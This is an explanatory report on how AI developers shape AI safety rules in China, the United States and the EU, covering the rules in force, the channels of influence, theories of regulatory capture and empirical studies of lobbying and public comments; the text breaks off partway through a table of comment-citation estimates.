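# How AI companies influence AI safety rules in China, the United States and the European Union

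## The companies, the rules and the channels of influence

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) help write the rules that govern them. In China, the United States and the European Union, they comment on drafts, send staff to the committees that write technical standards, meet officials and legislators, and publish promises about how they will test their own systems. Governments invite much of this because the companies have most of the knowledge about what the newest models can do, but the companies also have money at stake in the outcome. Their involvement may weaken or strengthen safety requirements, and the evidence it leaves differs considerably between political systems. Here, a safety requirement means a developer's duty to take steps to prevent harm from its AI, such as testing, risk assessment, incident reporting, security or protection of users.

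### The companies and their stakes

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* lists the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as "frontier labs", and Meta is another. DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese developer, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) adds Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Alibaba. It cites assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models. Europe has one company of comparable ambition, Mistral in Paris, so EU rules on frontier models bind mostly foreign firms.

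The rules differ in which models and companies they cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). California sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Instead of counting operations, a US federal order of June 2026 singles out "covered frontier models", which The Washington Times (2026) describes as those above a certain level of advanced cyber capability. China's main AI rules have no frontier category and place duties on services offered to the public, whether the provider is Alibaba or a small chatbot company.

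The potential losses for companies are clearest in Europe. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also restrict a model from the EU market, as Borak (2026) noted in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*. The office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In the United States, the immediate risk is more often delay. Under the June order, the government asks companies for early access to new models, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the final version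 had cut the voluntary review from 90 days to 30. Two months matter to a company whose rivals release new models every few weeks. In China, a company may not open a chatbot to the public until it has completed the regulator's procedures.

Companies can gain from safety rules too. A duty that applies to every company stops competitors from saving money by skipping tests. One national rule is cheaper to follow than a different rule in each state, and fixed compliance costs are easier for a large company to bear than for a small one. A company may therefore favour both a strict duty and a weak penalty in the same law, and two frontier developers may want opposite things from that law.

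### Who makes the rules

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, meets in full once a year, and its Standing Committee passes most laws in between. On 6 November 2026 the committee adopted several laws, ratified an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and removed the industry minister, as Xinhua reported in *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China still has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but more pressing economic problems delayed it, according to *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025). By July 2026 China intended to speed up AI legislation, China Daily reported in *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). Most binding AI rules instead come from the Cyberspace Administration of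 China (CAC), an internet regulator that is also an office of the Communist Party. The CAC bases these rules on existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, so they need no vote in the legislature. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry, co-signs several of the CAC's rules and oversees industrial standards.

In the United States, Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would preempt (override) state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The White House acts through executive orders, which direct federal agencies but cannot by themselves create a licensing system for AI companies. The June order says it does not aim to create one, and NPR's *Trump signs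 AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes that regulation would have to come from Congress. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, and other agencies apply older laws within their sectors.

That leaves the states to write many of the binding American rules, and the federal government has tried to stop them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a December 2025 order as protection against the "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" that varying state laws produce. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since that month and maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency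 Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Democrats are about to take control of Congress after winning both chambers in the November midterms, partly on concerns about AI and data centres, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, then amend the text and must both agree to it. The AI Omnibus, a regulation that amends the AI Act, went through this process quickly. The Commission published its package on 19 November 2025, Parliament and ministers adopted the text in June 2026 (Leaseurope, a trade association), and it entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Much of the rule-making comes after a law is passed. According to a timeline by the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), the Commission still has to issue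 guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that will settle which duties it may limit for some of those systems.

Enforcement of the AI Act is split between the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities, which supervise most other systems. Many governments were late in setting up these authorities. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that only eight member states had notified the Commission of a single contact point by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. A board of member states, a panel of 60 independent scientists and an Advisory Forum support enforcement. The forum gives companies a formal seat. In November its members elected one co-chair for commercial interests, an executive of a Portuguese AI analytics firm, and one for non-commercial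 interests.

### Three subjects under one word

Officials and companies use "AI safety" for three subjects that need to be discussed separately. One is frontier-model safety, which concerns what a very capable model might do or help someone do. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation among the dangers.

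Controlling political content is different from ensuring safety, though Chinese rules often combine the two. If a company gets a rule on political speech loosened, no one becomes less safe from a dangerous model. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", and Qiao-Franco and van Beek explain that its official use extends to national security. The CAC's 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and they also forbid discrimination and protect personal data. The United States has a narrower rule on political content. An order of July 2025 keeps the federal government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas", in the words of the White House, but does not restrict private use.

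Other rules cover particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan, which the EU calls "high-risk". These rules bind the businesses that build or use such systems, many of which have never trained a frontier model. In the United States, Colorado passed a law on such decisions in 2024, and Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treats the Colorado court fight as the test case for state power.

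Mixing up these subjects leads to wrong conclusions about company influence. For example, the AI Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules by sixteen months for stand-alone systems and by a year for systems built into regulated products. But it also widened the AI Office's enforcement role, and enforcement against general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. Someone who looked only at the delays could conclude that the Omnibus simply weakened European AI law.

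### The main rules in force in December 2026

| Rule | Applies since | What it requires | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: provisions on recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | Services able to sway public opinion register their algorithms with the CAC; users can switch recommendations off | Uses; political content |
| China: provisions on "deep synthesis" | 10 January 2023 | Providers label deepfakes and check users' identities | User protection; political content |
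| China: interim measures on generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Lawful training data; a security assessment and registration for public services able to sway opinion | User protection; political content |
| China: labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content | User protection |
| China: amended Cybersecurity Law | 1 January 2026 | A general article commits the state to AI ethics rules and risk monitoring | General |
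| California: Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | 1 January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents; whistleblowers have protection | Frontier models |
| EU AI Act: banned practices | 2 February 2025; a ninth ban since 2 December 2026 | No social scoring, harmful manipulation or "nudification" apps, among others | Uses |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content | General-purpose models |
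| EU AI Act: models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity | Frontier models |
| EU AI Act: transparency | 2 August 2026 | Chatbots identify themselves as AI; deepfakes carry labels | User protection |

Providers whose general-purpose models were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU's high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, is due to apply from 1 January 2027. The table includes no US federal statute because the June order created a voluntary arrangement.

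### The four channels

A channel is a way for a company to affect a rule. The most open channel is **consultation**, in which a government asks for views on a plan or a draft and companies respond alongside everyone else. The earliest kind is a planning consultation, which a government holds on a national strategy before it drafts any specific rule. Other consultations cover small but practical matters. For example, the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template that some users of high-risk systems must fill in to assess effects on fundamental rights.

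A **standards committee** is a group of experts, many of them company employees, who write the technical details regulators use to judge compliance. If a statute requires "appropriate" testing, for example, the committee works out what that means. How quickly it works also matters. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, cites late standards as one cause of the compliance burden that the regulation was meant to reduce.

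**Lobbying** is direct contact with officials or legislators to change a rule. This section groups election spending with lobbying because a company that cannot persuade a legislator can help elect a different one. In the United States, companies do this mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them.

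A **voluntary commitment** is a public promise that no law obliges a company to make. Many frontier developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Such a promise can give a government a reason not to legislate, or supply wording for a later law. The present White House prefers this channel. On 29 September 2026 it announced an accord with the industry. According to the summary in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised working with AI companies "instead of regulating" them. Outsiders cannot always see the terms of voluntary arrangements. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August and had still not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains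 hidden* appeared in September.

| Channel | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The CAC posts drafts for public comment and hears companies in closed meetings. Missing: a public file of the comments | Agencies publish comments on proposed regulations and some plans; state legislatures hold hearings. Missing: any duty to consult on executive orders | The Commission publishes feedback on proposals; companies sit in the Advisory Forum |
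| Standards committee | TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, with company members; its standards are mostly non-binding, but assessors use them | NIST and private standards bodies. Missing: a committee whose text decides compliance with a federal frontier law | JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes standards for high-risk systems |
| Lobbying and election spending | Meetings, industry associations, and executives with seats in the legislature or its advisory body. Missing: a public lobbying register and election spending by companies | Quarterly federal spending reports, state registers, super PACs | A public register with yearly spending estimates, and published meetings. Missing: a counterpart to the super PAC |
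| Voluntary commitment | Joint safety pledges through an industry alliance | Safety frameworks, pledges to the White House, early government access to models | Codes of practice that help companies comply with the AI Act |

The European codes don't fit the last row exactly. A company may decline to sign a code, but the underlying legal duties still apply to it, so the drafters partly decide how a regulator will interpret the law. More than 180 organisations have signed the code on labelling AI-generated content, according to the European Commission.

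The Chinese column has gaps for two reasons. China has no competitive national elections, so companies spend nothing on national campaigns. Companies do lobby, in meetings and through associations, but no law requires anyone to publish who met whom or what they asked for. A Chinese developer can therefore persuade the CAC to soften a draft without leaving a public record.

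## Theories of company influence and what would count as proof

When a public record exists, it usually fits more than one explanation. Suppose a company asks legislators to drop a testing requirement, and they drop it. The company may have pressured them, told them something true about the test, helped them write a law that hurts a rival, or asked for something they had already decided to do. Scholars and politicians have based a theory of company influence on each of these possibilities. The theories differ on which rules should change and in which direction.

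### Capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry, over time, steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Scholars were already writing about it in the 1950s, but now associate it mainly with a 1971 essay by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in the essay. According to the economics publication ProMarket (2021), he reasoned that a rule can be worth a great deal to each of a few producers while costing each of millions of consumers very little. The producers therefore have a reason to lobby, finance campaigns and offer politicians jobs after they leave office, and a small group can organise this more easily than a large one. Consumers do not know about the rule and are not organised. Stigler concluded that an industry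 normally acquires its own regulation, which then works "primarily for its benefit".

Stigler had in mind rules that keep competitors out of a market. Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that recent complaints are mostly about the reverse, where firms weaken a rule or its enforcement. They call this corrosive capture. In one of their examples, two US banking agencies ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to federally chartered lenders.

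Companies can capture a regulator without bribing it. Ernesto Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella, whose work Carpenter and Moss cite, modelled regulators who would like to serve the public but give way because the industry threatens political or legal retaliation. Officials who deal with the same companies year after year may also come to share the companies' view of the problem without noticing. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described "information capture", a form that suits technical subjects. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises this as well-resourced participants submitting so much complex material that they gain control over the decision, and tests the idea on American comment files.

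Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, apply a similar argument to safety research. Companies tell governments that their tests for dangerous capabilities are rigorous, which makes a company's own safety framework look like an adequate safeguard. Companies also say that the science of testing is young, which makes a law look premature. In 2024, for example, Anthropic called this immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" in its response to SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor later vetoed. Both claims favour voluntary standards. Yew and Judge are concerned with how the safety techniques affect lawmakers' choices, and do not argue that the techniques are necessarily ineffective.

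Other critics point to how companies behave when a binding law is close to passing. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that large parts of the technology industry fought SB 1047, even though the bill would have imposed documentation and review duties on only the largest companies and a narrow class of models.

If regulatory capture is the main force, rules should become less strict between the first draft and the final text, especially where the subject is technical and few outsiders are watching. Binding duties should turn into voluntary standards or tests that companies run on themselves. It would count against this theory if a frontier developer asked for a stricter duty on itself and got it.

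### Expertise

Regulators know less about frontier models than the companies that train them do. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the detailed, fast-changing information that good AI rules would need. He concludes that they should rely on general law, such as fraud and liability law, and he expects large firms to shape any AI-specific rules in their own favour. Supporters of the expertise account agree that regulators lack this information, but conclude that they should ask the companies for it. Some regulators seem to share this view. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

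The thresholds that define frontier models show how a rule can go wrong without technical knowledge. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, writes that many of them predate "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability in a later stage of training. These thresholds would have missed such models even though they were plainly at the frontier. Ball would regulate the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally, which is technical advice that could make a law stricter.

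Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends his company's objections to SB 1047 on similar grounds. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, he says that the bill's precise tests would have been too rigid and soon out of date. He also says that its successor, SB 53, which California passed, could go further. Amodei presents the objection as engineering advice, while Yew and Judge read it as a way of steering lawmakers towards self-regulation. The wording of the objection doesn't show which reading is right. It would help to know whether specialists with no stake in the company raised the same problem, and whether the company offered a workable duty to replace the one it opposed.

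If companies influence rules through their expertise, the changes should mostly affect technical details and leave the purpose of the rule intact. Academics and rival companies should have made similar points about the same clauses. Some of the changes should make the rule stricter.

### Advantage over rivals

A safety rule can be useful and still help large companies against small ones. The economist Sam Peltzman makes this point about drug approval, as Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts. Established firms can bear the high cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective far better than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make American banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the business.

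On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", replied on X to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. He wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025), and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Sacks was using "capture" in Stigler's sense, in which a company wants more regulation because it keeps competitors out, whereas Yew and Judge accuse Anthropic of wanting less regulation.

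Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) replied at greater length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, and that startups are among its most important customers. He added that the company would prefer one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws but could not wait for Congress.

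*David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Sacks left the czar's post in March 2026 and became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. He repeated the accusation in August, writing that an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Models would queue for approval, he wrote, while China adopted no such constraints. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports Amodei's answer that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies down and favour smaller ones. Kahn accepts that large firms find compliance easier, but notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules.

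The exemption is a good answer for startups but a weaker one for mid-sized rivals. If compliance costs $6 million a year, a developer with revenue of $600 million would spend 1 percent of it, while Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $7 billion a year when Amodei replied, would spend less than 0.1 percent. Thresholds based on computing power can also come to cover smaller firms as training at today's frontier level becomes common, as Ball warns. None of this establishes Anthropic's motive, which is what Sacks's charge is about.

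If a large developer wants safety rules to give it an advantage over smaller rivals, we would expect it to favour duties with a high fixed cost and oppose exemptions for small companies, and we would expect those rivals to oppose the same duties. Anthropic's support for a revenue threshold, which exempts smaller companies, fits this pattern poorly.

### State direction

Companies have the smallest role in the remaining account. Governments want growth, security or political control, and companies succeed when they push in a direction the state already favours.

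Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, develops this view for China. The Chinese state makes policy for the AI industry, invests in it, supplies it with data and buys its products, so it has little commitment to strict regulation. It has regulated mainly because it fears losing control over public discourse. In 2018, for instance, app stores temporarily removed Toutiao, ByteDance's news service, and the authorities then required human oversight to align its content with socialist values. By 2023 a weak economy and American restrictions on chip exports had given the government more reason to regulate developers lightly. Zhang reads that year's measures on generative AI as a signal that the government favours growth, and thinks they offer the public little protection. If she is right, officials already wanted the lighter rules that companies asked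 for in 2023.

The same reasoning can apply in the United States, where an administration that sees AI as a race with China has its own motive for light rules, whatever companies say to it.

If this account is right, rules should loosen or tighten when a government's priorities change, even if companies have asked for nothing new. Chinese companies should win concessions on duties that slow growth, but not on political content. It would be hard for this account to explain why a company obtained something its government had firmly opposed.

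### Why a matching rule does not prove influence

A rule that suits a company is consistent with all four accounts. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has argued for years that scholars diagnose capture too easily. Many studies find that agency decisions correlate with an industry's wishes, but few rule out other causes, according to the summary of *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014). For example, officials may be representing a constituency, or the industry's interest may coincide with the public's. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, argued that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

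Even a frank private letter may not prove that companies influenced a regulator. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older such a commission became, the more it would take the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it contains only a prediction by a man with a stake in the outcome.

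Their own standard has three parts. A person who alleges capture should:

- state what the public interest required, in a form that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Showing that a company had a motive is not enough to meet the last part of the test. Carpenter and Moss admit that such a demanding test will miss some real cases. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one, from weak capture, where company influence reduces a rule's benefits but does not eliminate them.

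The public interest is the hardest part to establish. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the intent of the statute as a benchmark. That works when an agency applies an existing law, but not when legislators are still writing one, which is when much of the lobbying over AI takes place.

An invented example shows why causation is also hard to prove. A draft rule scores 10 for strictness, a company writes to legislators asking for a 4, and the final rule scores 6. The company asked for a cut of 6 points and got 4, or two thirds. Its influence, however, is the difference between the final rule and the rule legislators would have passed if it had stayed silent. That difference is zero if they would have passed a 6 anyway, and 3 points if they would have passed a 9. The drafts and the company's letter would be the same in both cases, so a researcher cannot tell from them which is true.

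The "two thirds" figure also depends on how the company bargains. If it had first asked for 2, the same final rule would have given it only half of its request. A company can influence a rule before the first public draft, too. If the company had privately persuaded officials to cut a planned 14 to 10, and the rule then stayed at 10, the public record would show no change in the company's favor.

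Claims about influence therefore need sorting by how much evidence supports them. There are three levels of proof:

1. **Request.** A company's request is on record, in a comment, a letter, a leaked document or a credible report of a meeting.
2. **Match.** The rule then changed in the way the company had asked.
3. **Cause.** There is evidence that the request was the reason for the change. An official may have said so, or internal documents may show it. Copied wording is weaker evidence, because officials can borrow a company's phrasing for a change they had already chosen.

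The claim that Google influenced the EU's AI Act reaches the second level. Google asked for open-source software to fall outside the law, and the final text exempts much of it, as Yew and Judge note. Reaching the third level would prove influence but not capture, because the change might have served the public. In China, many claims fail at the first level because the CAC does not publish the comments it receives, so a lack of proof there is poor evidence that companies lack influence.

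### What makes a rule strict

The example uses a single score for strictness, but strictness has five aspects, and a rule can become stricter in one and weaker in another.

| Aspect | A stricter rule | A weaker rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Every developer above a low threshold | Only the largest developers, or none that release open models |
| What it obliges | Run specified tests and act on the results | Publish a policy of the company's own choosing |
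| Who checks | A regulator or independent auditor with access to the model | The company itself |
| What the penalty is | A fine in proportion to worldwide turnover, or a ban from the market | A small fixed fine, or nothing |
| When it applies | Soon, and to models already on sale | Years later, or only to new models |

A bill can change in several ways at once. The amendments to SB 53 listed in a California State Assembly analysis include a lower maximum penalty, narrower whistleblower protection and less public disclosure. There is no common scale for weighing months of delay against a million dollars off a fine, so a fair comparison of two drafts considers each aspect separately.

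Stricter rules also do not always make AI safer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) shows this with a mathematical model in which one company builds a general-purpose system and others adapt it for particular uses. A regulator sets a minimum safety standard for the builder, the adapters or both, and the builder then decides how safe to make the system. In the model, a weak standard that binds only the adapters can leave the final product less safe than no standard would. A plausible reason is that the builder does less safety work when the law requires the adapters to make up the shortfall. Suitable standards for both kinds of company improve both safety and performance.

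The reverse can happen when legislators soften a duty that nobody can fulfil. A draft might require developers to prove that a model can never help anyone commit a serious crime. No test could prove this, so developers would have to stop releasing models or file meaningless assurances, and a regulator that knew the duty was impossible might not enforce it. If legislators instead required developers to test for specified dangers, let an outside evaluator repeat the tests, and fix serious problems before release, the duty would demand less on paper but could prevent more harm.

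Companies can also call a duty unworkable when it is merely expensive. If a company has already run a test on its own models, its claim that the test is impossible deserves little weight. Removing an impossible test that nobody would have enforced may not reduce safety, but if nothing replaces it, the public misses the protection that a workable test could have provided.

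## Interviews, comment files and coded press reports

Several research teams have looked for company influence across many cases, rather than following a single rule from first draft to adoption. They interviewed people who work on AI policy, coded news articles, and analysed Senate hearings and thousands of public comments. These methods are good at identifying companies' tactics and arguments, but much weaker at showing that a rule changed because of them.

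### Setting the terms of the debate

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), Kevin Wei held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. He spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. He showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

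| Route of influence | What it means | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, events and trade associations | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, jobs and access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding important facts and publicising favourable ones | 9 |
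| Status | Officials defer to executives' expertise or prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events and ties to journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Money for campaigns, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Giving officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Interviewees described several kinds of agenda-setting. Companies told officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. They published their own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which some interviewees thought would become the starting point for any law. The former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details because they know far more about them than anyone else in the discussion. Others said that companies wanted rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the models themselves.

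The ranking shows how many interviewees thought a route mattered, not how much it achieved. Interviewees chose from a list the researchers gave them, and a gap of two interviews between first and second place means little. Wei and his co-authors did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the people who knew most about the companies' requests are missing. The ranking is also nearly three years old. In early 2024, four interviewees considered donations important, and a fifth expected them to become important.

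Most interviewees did not think that the industry had captured American AI policy. When they worried about capture, they usually feared that it would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought that legal barriers would make no difference in a market where a training run costs a billion dollars. The interviewees' view of the industry was therefore closer to Yew and Judge's than to David Sacks's. Interviewees also named 14 goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to keeping the country competitive. That makes it hard to meet Carpenter and Moss's first condition for proving capture, a clear statement of what the public interest required.

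Some agenda-setting happens in public. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. At the first hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery publicly made the request that Wei's interviewees described, asking for rules on specific uses of AI rather than "regulating the technology itself".

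Leach argues that industry witnesses brought three beliefs to the hearings and senators adopted them: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies are defending American values against China. In the best example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the first hearing that AI might one day help with climate change and cancer, but that current systems could not yet do this. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's productive uses, without Altman's caveat.

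Other examples are weaker because the senators spoke before the company witnesses. Senator Cory Booker and William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA both said that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally at the third. At the first hearing, Senator Chris Coons also warned about AI that reinforces Chinese Communist values, but the start-up executive whom Leach quotes opposing a Chinese approach did not testify until the fifth. The senators may have heard these ideas from companies elsewhere, or they may have held them already, as the state-direction account would predict.

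Leach coded the hearings alone, looking for ways of thinking that the industry dominated. The paper says that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but its appendix lists 21 witnesses and describes only eight of them simply as tech industry.

### Counting tactics in news reports

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues tried to count the industry's tactics. The team, from Trinity College Dublin, Edinburgh, Delft and Carnegie Mellon, listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from direct ones such as lobbying, political contributions and bribery to much looser ones such as sponsoring events or exaggerating what a technology can do. Two researchers separately read each of 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they found. The final count was 249 instances.

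The team drew 25 of the articles at random from a pool of articles about capture that its members had collected. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around four events: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. To find them, the researchers started with more than 24,000 search results, kept only Reuters reports because of the agency's reputation for reliability, and then selected by title.

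The results depended heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. They found lobbying in 40 percent of the articles from their own pool but in only 3 percent of the Reuters reports. For people moving between government and industry, the figures were 24 and 5 percent. Lobbying was hardly rare in this period, since advocacy came up as an important route of influence in 13 of Wei's 17 interviews. The Reuters figure is probably low because most lobbying happens in private and becomes news only when somebody leaks a document or publishes figures. A low count in a sample of news reports is therefore poor evidence that companies seldom use a tactic.

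The coding also required a lot of judgement. Before discussing their answers, the two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles. They agreed on at least one mechanism in another 44, and on none in the remaining 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. This made the final list more consistent, but a different team might have produced a different list.

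Many of the 249 instances did not involve changing a rule. The second-largest category, after public argument, was breaking or stretching existing laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. This may be a sign of weak enforcement, but infringing copyright, for example, does not weaken a safety requirement.

News reports are a better source for the arguments that companies and officials make in public. In this sample, the claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15. Reports can also point researchers to cases worth investigating. They are less reliable for tracking trends. The Reuters articles contained about two mechanisms each in the first two periods and about three around the Paris summit in early 2025. That number may have risen because companies became more active or because reporters became more interested in them.

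Birhane and colleagues call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but state that they did not measure its extent or causes. One of the researchers says in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* that the team cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

### What businesses say they want

Businesses do not reject AI rules outright when a regulator asks for their views. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 responses to a 2020 European Commission consultation, held the year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Respondents rated the importance of six possible mandatory requirements from 1 to 5, including requirements on the quality of training data, accuracy and human oversight.

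Businesses gave an average rating of 4.18, compared with 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for non-governmental organisations. Technology companies gave slightly lower ratings than other businesses, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with a strong commercial AI sector.

A company can rate human oversight as very important and still want to check its own compliance, so even an average of 4.18 leaves room for disagreement about enforcement. The written comments show the disagreements more clearly. Businesses generally preferred more self-regulation, while a migrants' rights group wanted an outside body to do the checking. One technology trade association opposed strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not at fault. The argument was therefore more about who would enforce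 the requirements and who would pay when something went wrong than about whether to have requirements.

The consultation took place more than two years before ChatGPT was released, so it does not show what frontier developers wanted from the Act's later rules on general-purpose models. The responses also record only public positions, and Wei and colleagues, drawing on press reports, write that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

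### What businesses put in their comments

American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule. Tran and colleagues used the published comments to test Wagner's information-capture account. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and kept 2,664 after removing very short comments, copies from organised campaigns and unreadable files.

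The researchers then used a language model to find the sources that each comment cited. Longer comments usually cite more sources, so the researchers estimated how many each type of commenter would cite in a comment of typical length. The table gives these estimates.

| Commenter | Sources cited | Research articles, relative to businesses | Legal sources, relative to businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
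| Universities | 9.6 | 8.2 times as many | No clear difference |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 | 3.4 times | 2.2 times |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 times | No clear difference |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | No clear difference | 3.3 times |
| Businesses | 4.0 | – | – |
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times | 0.5 times |

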